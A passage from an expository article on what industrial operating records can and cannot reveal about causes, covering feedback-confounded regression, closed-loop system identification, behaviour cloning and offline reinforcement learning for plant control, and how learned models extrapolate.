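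Box (1996), in *Quality Quandaries*, warns that a regression on such data may predict future values usefully and still be "totally misleading" about causes. The timid operator's reactor is a clear example. The fitted line has the wrong sign, yet it accounts for 96% of the variation in temperature, with a typical error of only 0.4 °C. While that operator runs the valve, anyone can forecast the temperature from the coolant flow. But someone who used the line to decide how to cool a hot tank would close the valve, and each step of closing adds 2 degrees. The forecasts were good because of the operator's habit, and anyone who closes the valve to cool the tank departs from that habit.

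Box also warns that regression can go disastrously wrong when the errors in successive readings are not independent. Errors are rarely independent when a plant logs a slow tank every second. The confidence intervals above assumed independence, so a real analyst would probably be overconfident in an estimate that was already wrong.

### Two reactors with the same record

One might hope that a cleverer method than a straight line would find the true effect. It can't, at least not from those two columns of data alone. Suppose d and e both follow bell curves, and imagine another reactor in which coolant really does heat the tank:

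T = 80 + 1.96u + w

Here w is a random disturbance, unrelated to the coolant, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 °C. When the constants are matched exactly, this reactor produces pairs of coolant and temperature readings with the same joint distribution as the timid operator's, so any average, correlation or curve computed from those pairs is the same for both reactors, apart from chance. An analyst can tell the two reactors apart only if someone moves the valve for a reason unrelated to the load.

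Bareinboim and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that this situation is normal. They describe a system by one equation for each observed variable, plus some unobserved influences. Each such system determines the answers to questions at all three of Pearl's levels, which are, in ascending order, association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every system, knowing all the answers at one level does not determine the answers at the level above. "Almost every" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

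Like the reactor, every system without exception has a counterpart with the same observational probabilities but different effects of intervention. The proof covers systems that have no circular causation and whose variables take finitely many values. A feedback loop counts as non-circular if one treats the temperature at 14:00 and the temperature at 14:01 as separate variables.

Bareinboim and colleagues also give an invented medical example in which a drug appears to raise survival but actually lowers it. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease and usually survive it. Resistance also tends to cause high blood pressure, and physicians give the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% would if nobody did. Hidden resistance makes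 taking the drug and surviving occur together, much as a hidden heat load did with coolant and high temperature.

Observational data can be sufficient under certain assumptions, and much of the best-known work in causal inference concerns those assumptions. For this reason, Bareinboim and colleagues state that the theorem is not a general impossibility result. Bareinboim (2025) describes causal inference as a procedure that takes a question, assumptions and data, and returns whether the question has a computable answer. *Causal Inference* (2025) likewise defines the subject as one that needs assumptions beyond those for studying associations. The useful question about an operating record is therefore which assumptions someone is prepared to add to it.

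For the reactor, the analyst could start logging the load and assume that nothing else affects both the coolant flow and the temperature. Comparing periods with equal load but different coolant flow then gives an estimated effect of −2.

Another approach is to find something that changes the coolant flow and affects the temperature only through that flow, which statisticians call an instrumental variable. Suppose the small variation e comes from pressure changes that another unit causes in the coolant main, and the historian stores that pressure. The covariance of T with e is −2 × 0.01, and the covariance of u with e is 0.01. Dividing the first by the second gives −2 for both the experienced operator and the timid one, even though nobody logged the load. But if the other unit also warms the feed, the method gives a wrong answer and the three logged columns may show no sign of it, so someone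 who knows the pipework has to rule that out.

Under the theorem, even a full set of experiments is generally not enough to answer questions about particular past events, such as whether an adjustment ten minutes earlier would have kept last night's temperature below 88 °C.

### What feedback does to the data

Logging the load removes the bias, but the record may still contain little information about the coolant's effect. If the experienced operator followed u = 2d exactly, the equations T = 80 + 4d − 2u and T = 80 would fit the record equally well, and so would many others. The analyst can distinguish them only because of the small variation e, which contributes just 0.01 out of the coolant's total variance of 4.01. More readings do help in this case, but if the thermometer is noisy, the analyst needs about 400 times as many as if the coolant had varied by the same amount independently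 of the load.

Engineers use the word "excitation" for variation in a plant's inputs that is large and independent enough to reveal their effects. The experienced operator moved the valve a great deal but provided little excitation. The shape of the variation also matters. *An Algorithm for Finding Process Identification Intervals from Normal Operating Data* (Bittencourt, Isaksson and colleagues, 2015) reviews the formal conditions. Without feedback, a common type of linear model needs an input varied enough to separate the effects of all the past input values in the model. A single lasting step in the coolant is enough for a model with only one such value. Over a long record, the step shows where the temperature settles but little about how it gets there.

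An automatic controller makes matters harder, because it computes the input from the very output that the analyst wants to explain. Let y be the temperature's departure from 80 °C, and suppose that each minute

next y = 0.9y − 0.2u + a random disturbance

while the controller adds one step of coolant for each degree of excess, so u = y. Substituting gives next y = 0.7y plus the disturbance. A plant with coefficients of 0.7 and 0, in which coolant does nothing, would leave the same record. So would one with 0.5 and +0.2, in which coolant heats. Shardt and Huang, in *Data Quality Assessment for System Identification*, derive the general result for this kind of controller, whose output is simply proportional to the error. If the plant has no delay, one column of the equations that the analyst must solve is a multiple of another, so the equations have no unique solution.

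Data from such a closed loop can still be enough to estimate the coolant's effect on temperature. The most common event that helps is a change of setpoint. Suppose the experienced operator gets a new target of 82 °C for a week, for a reason unrelated to the feed. On average, the operator will run the coolant one step lower and the temperature will be 2 degrees higher. Dividing the change in temperature by the change in coolant gives the correct effect of −2 degrees per step, with no measurement of the load.

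Changing the controller also works. If an engineer retunes it from u = y to u = 2y, the coefficient in the record drops from 0.7 to 0.5, and the difference is the missing −0.2.

Even with a fixed setpoint and a fixed controller, the disturbances alone sometimes provide enough excitation. The controller must be complex enough compared with the model, which roughly means that its rule must use readings from at least as far back as the model does. A delay in the plant can serve the same purpose. If the coolant takes an extra minute to act, the next temperature might be 0.9 times the latest reading minus 0.2 times the one before. The analyst can then separate the two effects because they depend on temperatures from different minutes. But most industrial controllers are simple, so they will rarely be complex enough for a detailed model.

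Meeting this condition in theory isn't enough either. Bittencourt and colleagues report that in their experience, closed-loop data with a constant setpoint very rarely lead to useful models, even simple ones. Any mistake in the analyst's description of the disturbances biases the estimated effect of the input. With a constant setpoint, reducing that bias requires letting disturbances of a given size move the input more, which conflicts with the usual aims of control, so a well-controlled plant tends to produce poor data for estimating the input's effect.

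Shardt and Huang are more optimistic, based on an experiment with a heated tank. They kept the temperature setpoint at 43 °C, ran the tank in four different conditions, and fitted a simple model to the closed-loop data from each. Their index of data quality never exceeded 30, well below the common upper limit of 10,000. They judge the resulting models to be close to those from step tests, in which someone deliberately changes the input and watches the response.

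The published coefficients look less encouraging. At one reading a second, they imply time constants (the time the tank takes to complete about 63% of a change) of about 76, 200, 333 and 100 seconds, while the step tests gave 52, 73, 133 and 56. The closed-loop estimates put the four conditions in the same order as the step tests, but they were 1.5 to 2.7 times as long. Some of the margins of error are wide, and step tests have errors too, but a good score on the index did not guarantee an accurate model.

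Box and MacGregor (1974), in *The Analysis of Closed-Loop Dynamic-Stochastic Systems*, warned that the standard methods for data without feedback, including the usual checks on the finished model, can lead to incorrect models when analysts apply them to closed-loop data.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. *Parameter Estimation with Closed-Loop Operating data*, by the same two authors, distinguishes estimating everything about a plant from estimating only the combinations needed for its control equation. Pandit and Wu (1977), in *Modeling and Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems from Operating Data*, successfully modelled a paper-making process from its operating data and showed how to assess the existing control equation and obtain an improved one.

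### Searching three years of one plant's records

Bittencourt and colleagues wrote a program that searches a plant's operating records for data suitable for identifying a model of the process. They ran it on 37 months of records from 195 control loops at a chemical plant belonging to the Swedish company Perstorp. The data were recorded at four samples a minute, for a total of about 1.15 billion samples. The program took less than three hours on a desktop computer and marked about 1.45% of the samples as possibly suitable.

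It applied a series of increasingly demanding tests. A stretch of data had to stay in one mode, automatic or manual, for at least ten minutes. It had to contain a step in the setpoint if the loop was in automatic, or in the valve signal if the loop was in manual. The output had to vary. The equations for the model's coefficients had to be well conditioned, so that small errors in the data would not produce large errors in the solution.

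The last test was for Granger causality. An input Granger-causes an output if past values of the input improve a prediction that already uses past values of the output. In one stretch of data, recorded while a temperature loop was under manual control, the valve hardly moved while an outside disturbance changed the temperature. That stretch passed the earlier tests but failed this one.

The program found every interval in which Perstorp's engineers were known to have run identification experiments, and models built from those intervals closely resembled the engineers' own. This is good evidence that the program does not overlook clear cases, but weaker evidence about the other intervals, because most of them had no experiment to compare with.

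The overall figure of 1.45% is also an average over very different types of loop. In automatic mode, the program accepted 39,141 of the 79,334 stretches it scanned from flow loops, whose setpoints changed often, but only 41 of 48,739 from temperature loops. Multiplying the number of intervals by their average length shows that flow loops supplied about 99% of all the marked data. The 50 temperature loops supplied about 33 hours, out of more than a million loop-hours. The record therefore contains plenty of material for learning how valves affect flows, but almost none for learning how they affect temperatures, which is what the reactor's operator wants to know.

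These shares count only data that the program marked as suitable for linear models of one input and one output, because it was meant to help engineers tune simple controllers. It deliberately skipped constant-setpoint data, and its authors chose the four thresholds, so looser ones would have marked more. Data unsuitable for this purpose may still be good for forecasting or for recognising normal operation.

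The tests can also accept data they should reject. They count manual mode as operation without feedback, but an operator who responds to the plant is also a feedback controller. If the timid operator moves the valve after a phone call and the stronger feed arrives ten minutes later, coolant flow will help predict the rise in temperature, so the stretch could pass every test and still yield a coefficient with the wrong sign.

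Rotari and Kulahci (2025), in *Correlation to causality*, recognise most of these problems from their own projects with manufacturers. Mature plants run at settled conditions, so their data vary little. Many operate in closed loop or under close manual control. Sensors and procedures change, so often only the most recent data are relevant. The companies usually collected the data to trace bad batches, not to study causes.

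They recommend using the record to list possible causes. In a 3D-printing plant, they had data on 53 process variables from 18 production batches. Statistical screening picked out three that seemed to matter for the product's strength, and process engineers linked these to three machine settings. An eight-run experiment then found evidence of an effect for two of the settings. With so few runs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the third.

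Cutting 53 candidates to three is valuable when every experiment costs money, but the screening can also discard a real cause. In the experienced operator's record, coolant flow has almost no correlation with temperature, so the screening would probably drop it, even though it is the most important control on the reactor.

### Failures that never reach the log

Records also contain very little about the faults that engineers most want to predict. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues, 2026) explains that industrial machines are built to be reliable and often deteriorate over months or years before a fault becomes visible. Most of the data therefore comes from healthy operation, with too few faults to train a model to recognise them. Good maintenance makes the shortage worse, because crews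 repair or replace parts before they fail.

Feedback also hides the early stages of failure. As deposits build up in the reactor, the controller opens the coolant valve to compensate. At a load of 150 kilowatts, a fall in the heat-transfer coefficient k from 0.05 to 0.045 raises the flow from 50 to about 56 litres a minute, and the temperature stays at 80 °C. The temperature starts to rise only when k falls below about 0.042, with the valve already fully open at 60 litres a minute. If the crew always cleans the tank when the flow reaches 56, the record never includes that rise.

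Replacing parts on a schedule hides how long they would have lasted. Suppose a plant changes every pump after twelve months. Its records can be used to estimate how often pumps fail in their first year, but not whether the surviving pumps would have lasted thirteen months or ten years. A record with no failures also doesn't prove that failure is very unlikely. If independent reactors have run for a total of 300 reactor-years without an explosion, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk is still about 1% per reactor per year. That limit applies only while crews keep maintaining the reactors as before.

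Maintenance can make a warning sign look reassuring in the records. Suppose that 60 out of 100 strongly vibrating pumps would fail within a month if left alone, but the crew replaces 99 of every 100 before they fail. The record then shows about 0.6 failures for every 100 pumps that vibrated strongly. If ordinary pumps fail at a rate of 1 in 100, strong vibration appears to go with a lower risk of failure. A model fitted to these data could forecast failures accurately for as long as the crew kept replacing vibrating pumps. But if a manager used its forecasts to decide which pumps to leave alone, about 60 of every 100 strongly vibrating pumps left in service would fail within a month.

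Because examples of faults are scarce, engineers mostly train fault detectors on healthy data and have them flag any departure from it. Such a detector might flag a coolant flow of 58 litres a minute at an ordinary load, but its training data doesn't link that flow to deposits or show how long the crew has before the valve is fully open.

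## Can a model trained on operators' decisions do better than the operators?

Operators' habits make it hard to work out from a record what the coolant valve does. But the same record shows how experienced people ran the reactor, so an engineer who wants a controller rather than an explanation could train a model to imitate them, which is called behaviour cloning.

Each minute of the record becomes one example. The inputs are readings the operator had, such as the temperature, the heat load and the current coolant flow, and the answer is the flow the operator chose next. The fitted model turns readings into valve settings. The method takes little work because nobody has to define a good result, but without that definition the model copies bad decisions as readily as good ones. It also cannot learn to respond to information missing from the record, such as a telephone call.

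### Why small errors add up

A clone learns from situations the operators got into, but once it controls the valve, its own errors can lead to situations they rarely or never faced. Suppose it sets the flow slightly too low and the tank warms to 84 °C. Good operators seldom let that happen, so the record has few examples of what to do at 84 °C, and the clone's next setting is likely to be worse. The tank may then reach 87 °C, for which the record has no examples.

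Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell (2010) worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a run consists of T decisions, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the clone departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. Then the clone's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most about εT². For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this limit is 10, while the worst possible run has a total penalty of 100.

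A clone with that error rate makes about εT = 0.1 slips in a run of 100 decisions, or one slip in every ten runs. The other factor of T comes from the fact that one slip can spoil every later decision. If each decision from the first slip onward counts as one extra error, the average is about 4.9 extra errors in a run of 100 decisions and 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the total. If the clone recovered immediately from every slip, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

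Getting close to those smaller figures usually takes an expert who can correct the learner. In DAgger, a method that Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the clone runs the system and an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The engineer adds those answers to the training data, retrains the clone and repeats the process, so the data come to include recoveries from the clone's own mistakes. The extra loss is then of order εT, provided that the expert could have recovered from any single slip with little further loss. The method needs new runs and new expert answers as well as the historical record, and on a real reactor those runs would mean letting a half-trained controller work the valve.

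*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra, 2024) narrows the gap. It shows that the chance of a clone departing from a consistent expert anywhere in a run can depend on how many complete runs the clone learned from, and not on how long they were. This holds if the clone uses one rule throughout and the engineer fits it with a standard logarithmic loss, choosing from a suitable family of models. A departure adds at most T to the clone's total error, so the expected extra error grows at most in proportion to T.

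This is compatible with the older bound. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the chance of at least one slip is 9.5%, and 9.5% of 100 is 9.5, slightly less than the older bound of 10. The improvement comes from longer runs also containing more examples, which lowers ε.

The theory is less encouraging for continuous actions, though, such as setting a valve's position. Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the expert is also smooth and disturbances to the system die out on their own. One exception is when the expert's data are sufficiently spread out, which is unlikely if the expert holds the tank near 80 °C all year. These are worst cases, and many plants tolerate small errors. On our reactor, a flow that is one litre too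 low for one minute hardly matters if the next setting is right.

### Copying the wrong cue

In the record shown earlier, the operator switched the coolant to manual at 14:05 and raised the flow at 14:06. If the operators always do it in that order, the mode column predicts extra coolant very well, and a clone that uses it will score very well on logged data. But when the clone runs the reactor, nobody switches to manual, so the clone never adds the coolant.

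Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. The extra information makes it worse than a clone that can't see the dashboard and has to learn from the road. De Haan and his colleagues reproduced the effect in simulated tasks, including Atari games, by adding the player's previous action to the inputs.

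Using previous actions as inputs is especially risky in plants because operators mostly leave valves alone. If they change the flow in one minute out of twenty, a clone that always repeats the present flow matches the record 95% of the time without controlling anything. Testing it on more logged data would not expose the fault. De Haan and colleagues use a limited number of live trials or questions to the expert to find which inputs matter. An engineer who knows the control room could also just delete the mode column from the training data.

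### Averaging out individual mistakes

A clone can do better than the operators it learned from if their mistakes differ. Suppose that in a certain situation 70% of the operators add coolant, which is right, and 30% leave the valve alone. A clone that reproduces those proportions is right 70% of the time, while one that always takes the most common action is right every time. But if 60% of the operators make the same mistake in another situation, the second clone makes it every time.

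*NeoRL* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a set of simulated tasks for testing methods that learn from logged data, provides fairly clean evidence of this. To imitate imperfect records, it added noise to working controllers' actions 20% of the time. In one dataset, for a simulated running robot, the controller scored 7,836 with noise and 9,020 without it. Clones trained on the noisy data scored between 8,964 and 9,136, so they recovered what the controller would have done without the noise but hardly improved on it.

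In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect with people. They trained networks like those used in language models to predict the next move in online chess games, using only games by players rated below a fixed limit. The networks were not given the goal of winning and did not search ahead. The researchers measured the networks' strength by having them play the chess program Stockfish at several levels. The network trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

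The network surpassed the players only when it chose its most probable move nearly every time, a setting researchers call low temperature. When it sampled moves in the proportions it had learned, it blundered as the players did. The players' mistakes also had to be varied. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not clearly surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its data.

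A plant is a harder case than chess. A chess position contains nearly everything the player needs, while an operator may be acting on a telephone call that the records don't include. The online games also came from many players who mostly never met, whereas a plant may have a dozen operators who trained one another and are therefore likely to share their mistakes.

### A clone that was slower than its teachers

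*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which shared habits caused trouble. In the simulated tank, which is much like ours, a polymer-forming reaction gives off heat, and the controller adjusts the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. The model learned from automatic controllers of a common type that responds to the present error and the error accumulated so far. The researchers drew these controllers' settings at random from a tenfold range, so some responded quickly and others very slowly.

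They ran 100 of these controllers for 100 simulated hours in each of three tasks and trained a clone on each set of runs. On their scale, the worst logged run scores 0 and the best scores 100. When starting up the reactor, the clone averaged 41.2, compared with 39.4 for the logged runs. When changing to a lower-density grade of polymer, it averaged 72.6, compared with 52.6. But when changing back, it averaged 4.7, compared with 41.4, because it was slow to correct the polymer concentration.

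Durkin and colleagues attribute this to the large share of slow controllers in the data. That can't fully explain it, because a copy of the average controller should score about average. Another likely reason is that slow controllers supply most of the examples where speed matters. Late in a run, the fast controllers have already reached the new grade, so nearly all the examples of a tank still far from it come from slow controllers. The clone then learns to make small adjustments in that situation.

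### Learning from results as well as decisions

Behaviour cloning ignores how decisions turned out, so the clone could not distinguish the brisk controllers from the slow ones. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the outcomes. It learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation, from logged decisions and their results, without new trials.

The engineer first defines a reward for each step, for example a penalty for every degree away from 80 °C and for every litre of coolant. The record then becomes a list of steps, each with a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. From these the procedure estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. It does so by repeatedly adjusting Q(s, a) towards

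r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and the discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Once the estimates settle, the policy takes the action with the highest value in each state.

This procedure can join good segments of different runs. Suppose that on Monday an operator warms the cold tank to 70 °C quickly but then overshoots badly. On Tuesday another operator takes twice as long to reach 70 °C but then settles neatly at 80 °C. Tuesday's ending gives the tank at 70 °C a high value, which the procedure carries back to Monday's fast start. The resulting policy starts like Monday and finishes like Tuesday, which no operator did. This works only if the two runs really pass through the same state. If Monday's tank reached 70 °C with a lot of unreacted feed in it and no instrument showed this, repeating Tuesday's actions from there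 would not produce Tuesday's gentle finish.

The maximum is the weak point because it includes actions that nobody tried. At a load of 180 kilowatts, the reactor's operators always set the flow near 60 litres a minute, but the model must still assign a value to a flow of 40. On weak feed, a flow of 40 was cheap and kept the temperature steady, so the model may well give it a high value at this load too. If it does, the policy selects 40, and the tank's temperature rises towards 110 °C.

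Even unbiased errors cause over-optimism. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 50, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 65 on average. The update passes that excess of 15 back to the preceding state, where another maximum can add to it. A learner with access to the plant would try the action, get a worse result than estimated and lower its estimate, but a learner with only a fixed record can't make that correction.

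Most of the remedies keep the policy close to the data. Some methods lower the estimated value of actions that are rare in the record, or train several models and penalize actions on which they disagree. Durkin and colleagues used implicit Q-learning, which never evaluates an action that is not in the data. It estimates how well the better of the logged actions turned out in each state, then trains a clone with more weight on those actions.

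This method worked very well on the polymer reactor. Its average scores on the three tasks were 98.6, 89.0 and 88.4, the last on a task where the plain clone scored 4.7. The best logged run scores 100, so the method produced reliably good control from very mixed data but did not, on average, surpass the best run in that data. It also had the advantage of data from 100 differently tuned controllers, which most plants can't provide.

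Durkin and colleagues also tried to correct the clone's actions with a second network, which predicts how far from target the reactor will be after each possible action. The controller then shifts the clone's action in the direction that lowers the predicted distance. An ordinary network predicted this distance with an average error of 0.47. A network restricted to bowl-shaped curves had an average error of 2.20, but its corrections worked better, raising the clone's score from 4.7 to 66.9. The two networks' corrections to the coolant temperature were often in opposite directions. As with Box's regressions, the model that forecast better was worse at showing which way to move the controls.

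### Safety against improvement

How close should the policy stay to the data? Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, give a formula that shows what is at stake. The policy chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(Q(s, a)/α) · b(a | s)^(λ/α)

Here b is the share of cases in which the operators took that action, α sets how strongly the policy favours high values, and λ sets how strongly it favours the operators' habits.

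Suppose that when strong feed was on its way, the operators waited for the temperature to rise in 95% of cases and added coolant early in 5%. The estimated value of adding coolant early is 2α higher than that of waiting. With λ = 0, the policy acts early 88% of the time, because any action the operators ever took is allowed, with no penalty for being rare. That share falls to 28% with λ = α and to 2% with λ = 2α.

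If the estimate is right, the strongest setting discards an improvement that was already in the record. If it is wrong, perhaps because the operators acted early only on days when the feed turned out to be mild, the weakest setting makes the model routinely repeat a choice that was rare and worked by luck. The engineer cannot determine from the formula which is the case. Han and colleagues' method, ACPO, adjusts λ automatically during training, typically raising it at first, while the value estimates are poor, and lowering it later.

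### How often these methods beat the data

Many early tests of offline reinforcement learning used large datasets from controllers that had explored widely, which plants don't allow. Qin and colleagues built NeoRL to be more realistic, with smaller datasets from more cautious controllers of simulated robots, an industrial process, stock trading and building energy. They compared six methods or variants with plain cloning on 51 datasets. The more elaborate method failed to beat the clone in half of the 306 comparisons. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions the data don't support, won 84% of its comparisons, but none of the other methods was significantly better than cloning overall.

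Those results make the methods look better than they would in a plant, because the researchers chose the best version of each by running it in the simulator. A plant has to choose using its records. When Qin and colleagues tried that on nine sets of data for a walking robot, their estimates of each policy's quality had almost no correlation with its real performance (−0.005 on average). The policy they ranked first scored 0.09 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while one picked at random would have scored 0.43. For a plant, choosing a policy may be a worse problem than training one, since a good policy is of little use if nobody can identify it.

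The follow-up, *NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025), used even narrower data. Fixed controllers with no added randomness produced the data for its seven tasks, which include long delays, outside disturbances and safety limits. In most tasks, policies trained with existing methods did not significantly outperform the controller that produced the data.

Han and colleagues tested ACPO on the same tasks in 2026. The table compares it with cloning and with TD3+BC, which had the highest total score of the older methods. TD3+BC combines value estimates with a penalty for departing from logged actions. A random policy scores 0, and a policy trained by trial and error in the simulator scores 100.

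| Task | Policy behind the data | Cloning | TD3+BC | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water pipeline with a long delay | 69.3 | 68.6 | 82.0 | 95.2 |
| Blood glucose control | 73.9 | 75.1 | 74.2 | 94.9 |
| Rocket landing in wind | 75.3 | 72.8 | 79.7 | 84.6 |
| Hopping robot, varying friction | 28.7 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 33.7 |
| Two masses joined by springs | 56.6 | 65.1 | 60.0 | 74.9 |
| Fusion device | 48.8 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 61.8 |
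| Running robot with a safety limit | 73.6 | 70.2 | 68.6 | 67.1 |

ACPO beat the policy behind the data on six of the seven tasks, and on the pipeline it closed most of the gap to the trial-and-error policy. This is clear progress over the six older reinforcement learning methods in the comparison, which beat the policy behind the data in 23 of 42 cases, often by only a few points. Some of ACPO's leads are still uncertain. On the rocket task, for example, it was 9 points ahead, with a standard deviation of 10 across three training runs.

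None of the methods beat the data on the running robot, because the data contain only safe running. The robot has to run as fast as it can without breaking a safety limit, and a violation ends the run with a large penalty. A method can learn from the data that faster is better, but not where the limit lies. One older method scored −422. A reactor's record has the same gap if the operators have always kept well below the temperature at which the reaction runs away.

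### Two cooling systems in real buildings

Live trials are rarer than simulations, and two of the best documented concern cooling. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes work by DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane at a university and at a commercial complex with shops and apartments. The model learned from the decisions of an automatic program, which used hand-written rules to choose how many chillers and pumps to run and at what settings.

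The learned controller and the rule-based one ran each site on alternate days for three months. The researchers compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and excluded the two hours after every changeover. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, although engineers had tuned the rules beforehand. Some of the savings came from making the cooling towers' water colder, which used more power at the towers but saved more at the chillers. The rule-based controller used a fixed setting for the towers.

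But learning from the old controller's logs went badly. The team had less than a year of them, and many settings had never changed. The model's predictions of energy use were accurate, but they often depended on the weather and the load and not at all on the control settings, so the model would have been useless for choosing settings. The engineers discovered this by changing one setting at a time in the model's input and comparing the predicted effect with what they knew of the equipment. They knew, for example, that running two chillers at low load should take more energy than running one.

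Choosing the inputs by hand, which cut 176 available measurements to 50, helped, even though it sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. The model still could not learn how the number of condenser pumps, which draw a lot of power, affected energy use. One solution was to discard the old controller's logs and train only on data collected while the learned controller was running, about a tenth as much. That controller deliberately explored in 5% of its choices, and the team retrained it every day.

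The savings therefore show what a model can do with new trials, but are weak evidence for learning from old records. The system also depended heavily on engineers. It had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements, and hand-written rules set how many chillers to run. It did not use a physical model of the buildings. The researchers could not run the side-by-side tests needed to measure how much each of these parts contributed.

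*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that comes closer to learning from the past alone. The researchers trained it on historical data from a commercial data centre in China. It then adjusted the fans and cold-water valves of the air-cooling units in two server rooms there. The default controllers were simple feedback loops that people had tuned conservatively. Over more than 2,000 hours of operation, the new controller broke no temperature limit, and the researchers report energy savings of 14 to 21%.

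They compensated for the narrow data with physics. Their model of the room has a built-in map of which sensors are near one another and which cooling units affect them. During training, its predictions must also be consistent forwards and backwards in time, as many basic physical laws are. Training penalises the policy both for departing from logged actions and for breaking this time-reversal rule. In a small test room with 22 servers, the full method saved more energy than a version without the rule. Conservative Q-learning, which had done so well on NeoRL, also saved energy there but let the air get too warm.

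The baselines are weaker than in the Trane trials. The savings of 14 to 18% come from days in the same week of May, with the new controller running some of the cooling units. The highest figures, 20 and 21%, come from comparing autumn periods when it ran all of them with the old controllers' performance in May. The new controller also did better at every server load in a longer trial, which ran it for two weeks and then the old ones for two weeks.

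The 14 to 21% saving also covers only the electricity used by the air-cooling units, not the chillers that supply their cold water. The new controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly further, which may have slightly increased the chillers' load. Unless the chillers' electricity use fell by at least the same percentage, the saving across the whole cooling system was smaller.

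## What happens to a learned model when conditions leave the range of its data?

Every learned model is fitted to data from a limited range of conditions. The running robot's data, for example, covered only safe speeds. Outside that range the model still outputs a number, but the number depends mostly on the type of formula the engineer chose before fitting it.

### How different models continue a curve

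Suppose the true relation is y = x² and the data cover x from 0 to 10, with no noise. Several common types of model can fit these data closely, but they disagree widely at x = 20, where the true value is 400.

A decision tree divides the range into intervals and predicts the average of the training values in each one. At x = 20 it uses the last interval. No training value is above 100, so the prediction can't be either.

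A ReLU network is a neural network whose units output zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line. Their sum is a chain of straight segments, and the last segment continues forever. If the data follow x² and end at x = 10, and the last segment matches the curve's value of 100 and slope of 20 there, the network predicts 100 + 20 × 10 = 300 at x = 20, where the true value is 400.

A Gaussian process starts from an assumed average and corrects it towards the data. Its kernel sets how strongly each data point influences the prediction, and with a standard kernel this influence fades with distance. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) shows that, far from the data, the prediction returns to the assumed average and the margin of error to its original width. If the engineer sets the assumed average to the mean of the training values, the prediction falls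 back towards 33. The wide margin is at least a warning, which an ordinary tree or ReLU network doesn't give.

A fitted quadratic gives 400 because its form happens to be right. For the cooled reactor, a quadratic is the wrong form. With the heat load held at 150 kilowatts, the tank settles at 20 + 3000/F degrees, where F is the coolant flow in litres a minute. A quadratic fitted to flows from 40 to 60 litres a minute matches this curve to within a quarter of a degree over that range, an error that ordinary measurement noise could easily hide. But the parabola reaches its minimum near 75 litres a minute and then rises, so it predicts that the tank will be as hot at 100 litres a minute as at 50.

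| Model | x² at x = 20 | Tank temperature at 100 L/min |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 400 | 50 °C |
| Decision tree | At most 100 | Just above 70 °C |
| ReLU network continuing the edge slope | About 300 | About 37 °C |
| Gaussian process, standard kernel | Falls back towards 33 | Falls back towards 81 °C |
| Fitted quadratic | 400 | About 81 °C |

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on x² between −3 and 3 and tested them outside that range. The ReLU network continued in straight lines. A network of sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, followed the curve best just outside the range, but it also ended in straight lines. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, while the correct value is 40,000.

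Increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150, all within the same range, cut a ReLU network's error inside that range from 0.40 to 0.05, mainly because its bends were better placed. Past the last bend, the network's output was still a straight line.

Extrapolating in a straight line is sometimes correct. A ReLU network trained on |x| extrapolates with almost no error if the data include the corner at zero, because the target consists of two straight lines and the data cover part of each. But a network trained on three teeth of a sawtooth won't produce a fourth, even though a sawtooth also consists of straight lines.

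Networks with many inputs, such as those for images, often behave differently. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments by Kang and colleagues on eight datasets. As the inputs became less familiar, predictions drifted towards a constant close to the best single guess for the training data. Rocha and colleagues consider this in some respects more dangerous than a runaway prediction. An operator would question a purity reading of 140% from a soft sensor, but probably not one of 97%.

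### Predicting the other side of a phase transition

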